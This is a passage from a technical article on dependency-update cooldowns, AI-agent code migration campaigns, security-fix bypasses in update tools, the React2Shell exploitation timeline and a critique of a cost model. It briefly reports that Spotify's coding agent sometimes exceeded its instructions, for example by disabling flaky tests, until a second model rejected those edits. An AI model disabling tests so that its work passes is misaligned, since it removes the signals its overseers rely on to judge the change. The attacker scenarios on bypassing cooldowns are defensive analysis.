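| 10, then 90 after three days and 900 a day later | 10 | 10 | 93 hours | 96 hours |
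| Three-day cooldown, then 10, 90 and 900 a day apart | 0 | 0 | 117 hours | 120 hours |

A campaign without stages is the worst plan against release A because it puts A into all 1,000 repositories at once, compared with 125 under the bot's randomly timed checks. Lengthening the first soak time to three days stops B at 10 repositories even if the canaries show no problem, since the registry withdraws B while the other 990 wait. A three-day cooldown before the campaign protects the canaries too, but the fix then takes five days to reach every repository.

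These waits apply if the owners treat the fix like any other release. They could shorten its soak times or skip some batches.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

Before AI agents could edit code reliably, senders had to write scripts for their campaigns, which limited what they could attempt. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) gives the example of a script that updates Java dependencies. The basic task is simple, but special cases had made the script grow to more than 20,000 lines. According to InfoQ's (2026) report on a conference talk by Spotify engineers, scripts had greatly shortened the company's migrations but could not handle a long tail of complicated ones.

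Spotify began looking into agents for this work in February 2025. An engineer now describes the change in ordinary language, and an agent called Honk edits each repository. By November, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests, and Spotify estimated that using the agent saved 60% to 90% of the time needed to write the changes by hand. The agent replaced only the script, and Fleetshift still selects the repositories, opens the pull requests and manages the merging. An engineer should therefore be able to use the same cohorts for an agent's campaign as for a scripted one.

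Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that Fleetshift's total had grown to more than 2.5 million merged pull requests by 2026, most of them without a human in the loop. That total covers several years and consists largely of scripted changes. The same article reports that a recent Java migration across the company's backend services took three days, which leaves room for at most two soak times of a day each.

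Spotify also sells Fleetshift and Honk to other companies. Its *Fleetshift FAQ* recommends that customers start with lower-risk services, check that the pull requests merge and the main builds pass, and then go on to the next tier. The customer chooses each group and decides when to continue. The product sends an alert if a build fails after a merge, but this doesn't catch a change that builds successfully and makes the program do the wrong thing.

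In June 2026 Sourcegraph (2026) released a test version of a similar product, Agentic Batch Changes, which it says can work on thousands of repositories. The agent writes a script for mechanical edits and passes those that need judgement to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Sourcegraph advertises that users can validate a change on a few repositories before sending it to the rest, and can approve every edit before it merges. Both products therefore support a canary batch, but apparently neither requires one. The approval step also depends on how carefully people review each edit when there are a thousand to approve.

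Agents introduce new kinds of failure, and Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes the worst as a pull request that passes its tests but is wrong, because reviewers find it hard to spot among thousands. Spotify therefore requires the agent's work to pass automatic builds and tests before a pull request can open. A second language model then compares the edit with the original instructions. It rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agent corrected itself in half of those, so roughly one session in eight failed this check for good. The model usually rejected a session because the agent had done more than it was asked, such as disabling flaky tests. Disabling tests would also remove a signal used to judge a canary batch. At the time, Spotify hadn't yet formally measured the second model's accuracy.

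In some campaigns the agent can't check its work at all. A later instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a project to move about 1,800 data pipelines to new versions of two datasets. The engineers gave up on one of the three types of pipeline because it varied too much between teams. The other two types rarely had tests that run at build time. With its first instructions, the agent often matched old data fields to the wrong new ones, so the engineers had to list every match in tables. They eventually rolled out 240 pull requests, but had to ask the teams that owned the pipelines to test each one by hand before merging.

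A successful canary batch also proves less when an agent writes the edits. A script makes the same edit everywhere, so when it breaks one repository, the sender can work out why, search for similar repositories and correct the script. An agent writes a new edit for each repository and may make a mistake in one that it avoids in a nearly identical one. A varied batch helps less with such mistakes because they aren't tied to a particular type of repository.

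Suppose an agent's first 100 edits in the example fleet are all correct. By the detection formula, a 3% error rate would produce a clean batch of 100 about 5% of the time, so the sender can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than 3%. But a 3% rate would still mean 27 faulty edits in the remaining 900 repositories. The canary batch can show that the agent's instructions are good enough to continue, but each remaining edit still needs its own tests.

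## What delay costs when the new version is a security fix

The sender of a campaign knows when a change is urgent and can shorten the soak times. An update tool delays an urgent release like any other unless it can recognise that the release is urgent. In the example fleet, a three-day cooldown makes the average repository wait 84 hours for a security fix. Most cooldowns therefore have a security bypass, but a fix can still get stuck in several places the bypass doesn't cover.

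### How the tools let a fix through

The update bots rely on advisories, which are public notices that certain versions of a package are vulnerable. An advisory on the version in use lets Dependabot skip its own cooldown, and GitHub promised that critical fixes would never be delayed. But the package manager that rewrites the lockfile may have a cooldown too. Dependabot bypasses the cooldowns in pnpm and Yarn by passing them a minimum age of zero whenever it prepares a security update.

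Renovate's bypass began when openjck (2018) pointed out, in *Update insecure packages immediately, even when schedule is set*, that a project that updates on Mondays could stay insecure for six days if a fix came out on a Tuesday. Renovate's maintainer replied that it was hard to know which updates were urgent, and considered a list of user-contributed rules. The version released that July instead used GitHub's vulnerability alerts, which the hosted bot needed permission to read. In 2020 the feature still worked only on GitHub. Renovate now removes both the schedule and the minimum age requirement for these updates.

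Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown for a package if the version in the lockfile has an advisory or the maintainer has retired it. This works without an update bot, but somebody still has to run the update command.

Bundler and Cargo leave the decision to a person, who has to hear about the fix first.

| Tool | What lifts the delay | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
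| Dependabot | An advisory on the version in use | The security update, and anything pnpm or Yarn has to add with it |
| Renovate | A vulnerability alert | The update that Renovate proposes |
| Hex | An advisory on the locked version, or its retirement | New releases of that package |
| Bundler | A developer sets the cooldown to zero for one command | Whatever that command updates |
| Cargo | A developer requests an exact version | That version |

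### Where a fix still gets stuck

A maintainer may fix a security flaw in an ordinary release and write the advisory days later, or never. Until the advisory exists, bots treat the release as a routine update and apply the cooldown to it.

An advisory can also name a package that the project doesn't appear to use. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, contains its own copy of parts of React instead of listing them as dependencies. When those parts turned out to have a severe flaw in December 2025, many dependency tools did not flag Next.js as vulnerable, according to Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*. The people handling the flaw therefore requested a second CVE for Next.js. The CVE list's operators later marked it as a duplicate. Davidson accepts that this was technically correct, but without a separate notice, many users' tools would not have alerted them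 to the flaw.

Even a prompt and accurate advisory has no effect in a repository where alerts or security updates are off, so GitHub advises checking that both are on before slowing down routine updates.

Other fixes get stuck because they need a second new package. React's upgrade instructions for several frameworks install new versions of `react` and `react-dom` alongside the repaired package. If the repaired package accepts only those versions, a developer who exempts it alone from the cooldown will get an error, because the cooldown still hides the other two. Dependabot avoids this in pnpm and Yarn by setting the minimum age to zero. With Renovate, an update can clear Renovate's own age check, and the package manager's cooldown can still block it.

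Alex Savio's *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* describes how two Python tools, uv and pip-audit, can conflict. uv chooses package versions and applies the cooldown. pip-audit then checks those versions against a live list of advisories and fails the build if one is vulnerable. If a maintainer announces a flaw and publishes the fix on the same day, the cooldown prevents uv from choosing the fixed version. The vulnerable version stays in the lockfile, and pip-audit fails every build until the cooldown ends.

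Requiring the fix by version number doesn't help, because uv removes recent releases from the list before it applies the project's version requirements. When a project required version 46.0.7 or later of the cryptography package, uv reported that only versions up to 46.0.6 were available and stopped.

uv has a setting that exempts a single package from the cooldown, so Savio's claim that the only way out is to wait is too strong, and the same article later mentions the setting. But somebody has to add the exemption each time, and Savio expects nobody to remove the old ones, so after a year or so the packages with the most security fixes would have no cooldown left. One team Savio works with gave up its eight-day cooldown and now runs pip-audit on every pull request and has a person review any change to the list of dependencies. Savio would prefer uv to look up advisories and exempt fixes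 automatically, roughly as Hex does.

The failing build at least alerts developers to the vulnerability. A project with the same cooldown but no auditor would stay vulnerable for just as long, and its developers might not know.

### Could an attacker use the bypass?

An attacker would need a false advisory against the previous version to pass a malicious release off as an urgent fix. Getting a CVE might not be hard, because many organisations can issue them, including private companies such as VulnCheck.

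But Dependabot uses GitHub's own advisory database, and GitHub reviews entries before it sends alerts about them. In the record of one later React flaw, reproduced by GCVE (2025), the advisory is marked as reviewed at 22:36 UTC on 11 December. An attacker would have to get a false advisory past the reviewer, and it would then have to go unnoticed while the bots acted on it. That is harder than uploading a package with a stolen token, though an attacker who also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account could make the advisory look authentic.

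A patient attacker could wait for a real advisory instead of faking one. Suppose version 2.4.1 of a package has a flaw and the maintainer fixes it in 2.4.2. An hour later, the attacker uses the maintainer's stolen token to publish a malicious 2.4.3. A tool that lifts the cooldown for the whole package may select 2.4.3 because it is the newest. pnpm's repair command exempts only the lowest fixed version, so it will select 2.4.2. Cargo's manual override is safer than Bundler's for the same reason, since setting Bundler's cooldown to zero could admit other new releases in the same command.

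Dependabot's zero age has a similar weakness, because pnpm and Yarn also stop checking the age of any transitive dependencies the fix brings in. An attacker would need to have compromised one of them in the same few hours, so the risk seems small compared with leaving a severe flaw open for days.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a cooldown can't distinguish a trusted maintainer's urgent fix from an attacker's release. Sonatype sells a product that tries to do so by analysing each release. An advisory helps distinguish them without any analysis of the package, as long as its writer and reviewer are both honest and careful.

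### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Each day of delay matters most for flaws that attackers exploit early. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts the vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, and measures how long after CVE publication that evidence appeared. Its chart also includes figures for 2025, which total 884 vulnerabilities, the same number as in the company's earlier report, *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026).

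| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, but the share exploited within the first month hardly changed (38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026). The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were years old. For the 61% that attackers first exploited more than a month after publication, a one-week cooldown would have made little difference to a project that otherwise updates promptly.

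Most flaws never reach the list of exploited flaws. New entries in the first half of 2026 amounted to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Compared with the previous six months, the number of CVEs grew by 45% and the number of newly exploited flaws by 10%. VulnCheck warns that evidence of exploitation often appears late, so the 1.4% may rise. A third of the exploited flaws were in website management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, so the rate for npm or PyPI packages could be quite different.

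Other companies' figures sound more alarming. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. The security company Qualys reported an average time to exploitation of minus one day, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026). Minus one day and 80 days can both be correct if the companies chose different flaws and dated them differently. The starting date is also uncertain. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck reports, said that the CVE's publication date simplifies a more complex reality.

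CISA now recommends installing the most urgent fixes within three days. It judges urgency by evidence of exploitation, how easily attackers can automate the attack, how much control the attack gives them and whether the system is on the public internet. A three-day cooldown without a bypass uses up all three days before the first repository can update.

### React2Shell, hour by hour

React, a JavaScript library for building websites, has a feature called React Server Components that runs part of a program on the server. On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported that an attacker could make such a server run their code by sending a single crafted request, without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182 or "React2Shell", got the maximum severity score of 10. The maintainers had a fix by 1 December and spent two days testing it with hosting companies, which added temporary protections. The maintainers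 published the fix and announced the flaw on 3 December, according to React (2025).

React's announcement has a date but no time. It was public by 18:56:49 UTC, when Schaumann (2025) linked to it in *CVE-2025-55182*, a message to a security mailing list. The table shows hours since that message, with all times in UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Hours | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December, 18:57 | 0 | The mailing list message links to the announcement |
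| 3 December, 19:07 | 0.2 | Advisories for Next.js and the React packages appear |
| 4 December, 03:25 | 8.5 | Davidson warns that the exploits in circulation are not genuine |
| 4 December, 21:30 | 26.5 | Rapid7 has confirmed that a working exploit is public |
| 5 December, 06:00 | 35 | Attackers compromise the first victims that Wiz knows of |
| 5 December, 06:52 | 36 | An attacker installs a cryptocurrency miner on a server in Japan |
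| 5 December, 15:00 | 44 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| 6 December, 00:53 | 54 | An attacker installs a backdoor on the same Japanese server |
| 7 December, 13:15 | 90 | The server's operator learns of the attack from a user |

The advisory times come from two OSV records, *GHSA-9qr9-h5gf-34mp* (2025) and *GHSA-fv66-9v8q-g76r* (2025). In this case, a bot that depended on advisories lost at least ten minutes, and perhaps a few hours if the fix reached npm well before the mailing list message.

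The sources disagree about when the attacks began. Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery* reports that Amazon saw two Chinese state groups start within hours of publication, and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* also describes attempts within hours. But if Davidson was right about the exploits in circulation, many of those early attempts would have failed. He puts the first real public exploit at around 30 hours after disclosure. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that Rapid7 had tested one by 4:30 p.m. Eastern time on 4 December, 26.5 hours after the mailing list message. The two times are consistent if the announcement came out a few hours before the message, or if Davidson was rounding.

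The first confirmed victims came soon after the working exploit. Wiz, a cloud security company, dates the earliest one it knows of to 06:00 UTC on 5 December. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) examined the Japanese server's logs and dates the first infection there to less than an hour later. More than 100 internet addresses sent that server suspicious requests between 5 and 7 December, and several attackers were using it at once before anybody noticed.

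Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, recorded attack traffic to about 600 unused internet addresses. They saw no exploit attempts before the announcement and a rapid rise afterwards. This suggests that publication started the mass attacks, though secret attacks on chosen targets would not have reached those addresses. They date CISA's listing to 8 December, but Rapid7 and GCVE's copy of CISA's record both give 5 December.

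Suppose every repository in the example fleet ran the vulnerable code on a public server and the fix became available at hour 0. If the fix bypasses the cooldown, the last repository gets it at hour 24, two and a half hours before Rapid7 confirmed the exploit. With a one-day cooldown and no bypass, 540 repositories are still vulnerable at hour 35, when the first victims reported by Wiz appeared. With a three-day cooldown, all 1,000 are vulnerable until the evening of 6 December, and the last gets the fix a day later.

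A seven-day cooldown would have delivered the fix on 10 and 11 December, just before CISA's 12 December deadline for US government agencies. But on 11 December React (2025) announced that the patched versions had two more flaws, which could crash a server or reveal its source code, and told everyone to update again. According to Cloudflare, one of the new fixes was also incomplete, so some projects needed a third update. A developer who had exempted the first fixed version by number would have had to exempt each later one too.

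Real projects would have been more exposed than the fleet in one way and less in another. A merged fix protects nobody until the owner deploys it, which can take days. But some hosts blocked the attack before their customers updated. Cloudflare's firewall rules had matched 582 million requests by 11 December, though many of those came from security companies' scanners rather than attackers. The Next.js team warned that upgrading was the only reliable protection.

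Hurrying also caused harm. Cloudflare accidentally took down some of its own services while rushing out its protection, The Stack reports. A bypass removes the time when people might find an honest mistake in the fix, so a fix for a severe vulnerability still needs its tests and, where possible, a short canary stage.

### Savio's cost model

React2Shell was an exceptional flaw. To decide whether a cooldown is worthwhile over a year, we also need to count the ordinary advisories and the attacks it prevents. Savio attempts this for a typical Python service with a formula for the yearly cost of a cooldown of *C* days:

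25 × max(*C*, 1) × *v* + 0.1 × *P* × *a*.

The first part is the cost of late fixes, assuming that 25 advisories a year affect the service. After each advisory, the service stays vulnerable for the length of the cooldown, or for one day if there is no cooldown, because a daily audit takes up to a day to find the problem. Each vulnerable day costs *v*.

The second part is the cost of malicious releases. A relevant one occurs 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. *P* is the chance that the service installs such a release before it is removed, and *a* is the cost of the resulting compromise.

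An eight-day cooldown raises the number of vulnerable days from 25 to 200 a year, an increase of 175. It also lowers *P* from 0.341 to 0.196. That prevents 0.0145 compromises a year, or one every 69 years. The cooldown breaks even when

*a*/*v* = 175/0.0145 ≈ 12,000,

which means that one compromise has to cost as much as about 12,000 vulnerable days. Savio thinks most teams are nowhere close to that and should have no cooldown, or a one-day one. For payment companies and others with much more to lose, the model recommends 14 or even 90 days.

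The model's inputs are guesses, as Savio acknowledges, and Savio trusts the result to about one significant figure, with 6,000 and 30,000 both plausible. For example, Savio assumes an average lifetime of 12 hours for half of malicious releases, three days for 30% and 60 days for 20%. On those assumptions, only 52% would be gone within a day, whereas 36 of the 41 releases in Santos-Grueiro's replay would have been. About two-thirds of the benefit that the model gives an eight-day cooldown comes from the three-day group, for which the replay offers little support.

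The claim that most teams are far from break-even doesn't follow from the model either. Suppose a compromise through an unpatched flaw does as much harm as one through a malicious release. A ratio of 12,000 then means each unpatched flaw has a 1 in 12,000 chance per day of leading to a compromise. By VulnCheck's figures, only about 0.5% of published flaws have known exploitation within a month (39% of 1.4%). If the rest do no harm in that time, break-even requires each exploited flaw to have a 1.5% chance per day of leading to a compromise. The chance was surely much higher for a public React server in December 2025, but it would be close to zero for a flaw in a program that only formats source code. The model doesn't distinguish between these kinds of flaw, and a team would need to know which kind makes up most of its 25 advisories.

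Savio also says a one-day cooldown adds no delay, because the formula takes the larger of the cooldown and the audit delay instead of adding them. But in the example fleet, a one-day cooldown without a bypass makes every repository wait a full day longer. Savio relies on lockfile hashes to stop malicious updates, but a hash only confirms that a file matches the one in the lockfile. When a bot updates the lockfile to a malicious release, it records that release's hash.

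### Changing one input at a time

The model's structure is still useful because it lets us see which guesses matter. The first five changes below each alter one of Savio's inputs. The last three rows all use a removal time of 3.1 hours, the median in the replay, and differ only in how quickly the project installs new releases.

| Inputs | Extra vulnerable days a year | Compromises prevented a year | Break-even (vulnerable days per compromise) |
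|---|---|---|---|
| Savio's own | 175 | 0.0145 | 12,000 |
| A bypass covers 90% of fixes | 17.5 | 0.0145 | 1,200 |
| 5 advisories a year | 35 | 0.0145 | 2,400 |
| 36 advisories a year | 252 | 0.0145 | 17,400 |
| 1 relevant attack a year | 175 | 0.145 | 1,200 |
| Three-day cooldown | 50 | 0.0071 | 7,000 |
| Removal after 3.1 hours, weekly updates | 175 | 0.0018 | 95,000 |
| Removal after 3.1 hours, daily updates | 175 | 0.013 | 13,500 |
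| Removal after 3.1 hours, near-immediate installation | 175 | 0.1 | 1,750 |

A bypass that lets 90% of security fixes skip the cooldown makes the cooldown ten times easier to justify. Savio's service has no bypass, which is realistic for uv but not for a project that gets its updates from Dependabot with security updates turned on. The 90% is also a guess, and the 10% of fixes that still wait could include the one for the year's worst flaw.

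Applying VulnCheck's figure of 45% growth in CVEs raises the number of advisories in the model from 25 to 36. This greatly increases the model's estimate of the harm from waiting, although the number of exploited flaws grew by only 10%. If AI tools and other new methods keep finding more flaws that nobody exploits, the model will make cooldowns look steadily worse even if the real danger stays the same. VulnCheck found known exploitation for only 14 of the 1,061 flaws it attributes to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for flaws in general.

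Faster removal of malicious releases can strengthen or weaken the case for a cooldown, depending on the project. A project that updates once a week has only about a 1 in 54 chance of checking during the 3.1 hours that the malicious release is online. An eight-day cooldown would add little protection against such attacks, because the weekly schedule already avoids nearly all of them, and it would still delay security fixes if the bypass failed. For this project, a cooldown is useful mainly against malicious releases that stay online for days.

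A project that installs each release almost at once would install all of those malicious releases, and the cooldown would stop them all. Build machines that fetch the newest allowed version on every run behave this way, and perhaps so do coding agents that update packages whenever a task seems to need it. If 90% of fixes also bypass the cooldown, the break-even for such a project falls to 175 vulnerable days per compromise. Even a team that takes advisories very seriously would probably accept that trade.

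The model includes only the project's own losses, so it understates the value of a cooldown for package maintainers, who could pass a worm on to their users. A maintainer who wanted to include users' losses would have to use a much larger *a*, and might reasonably choose a longer cooldown than the model gives.
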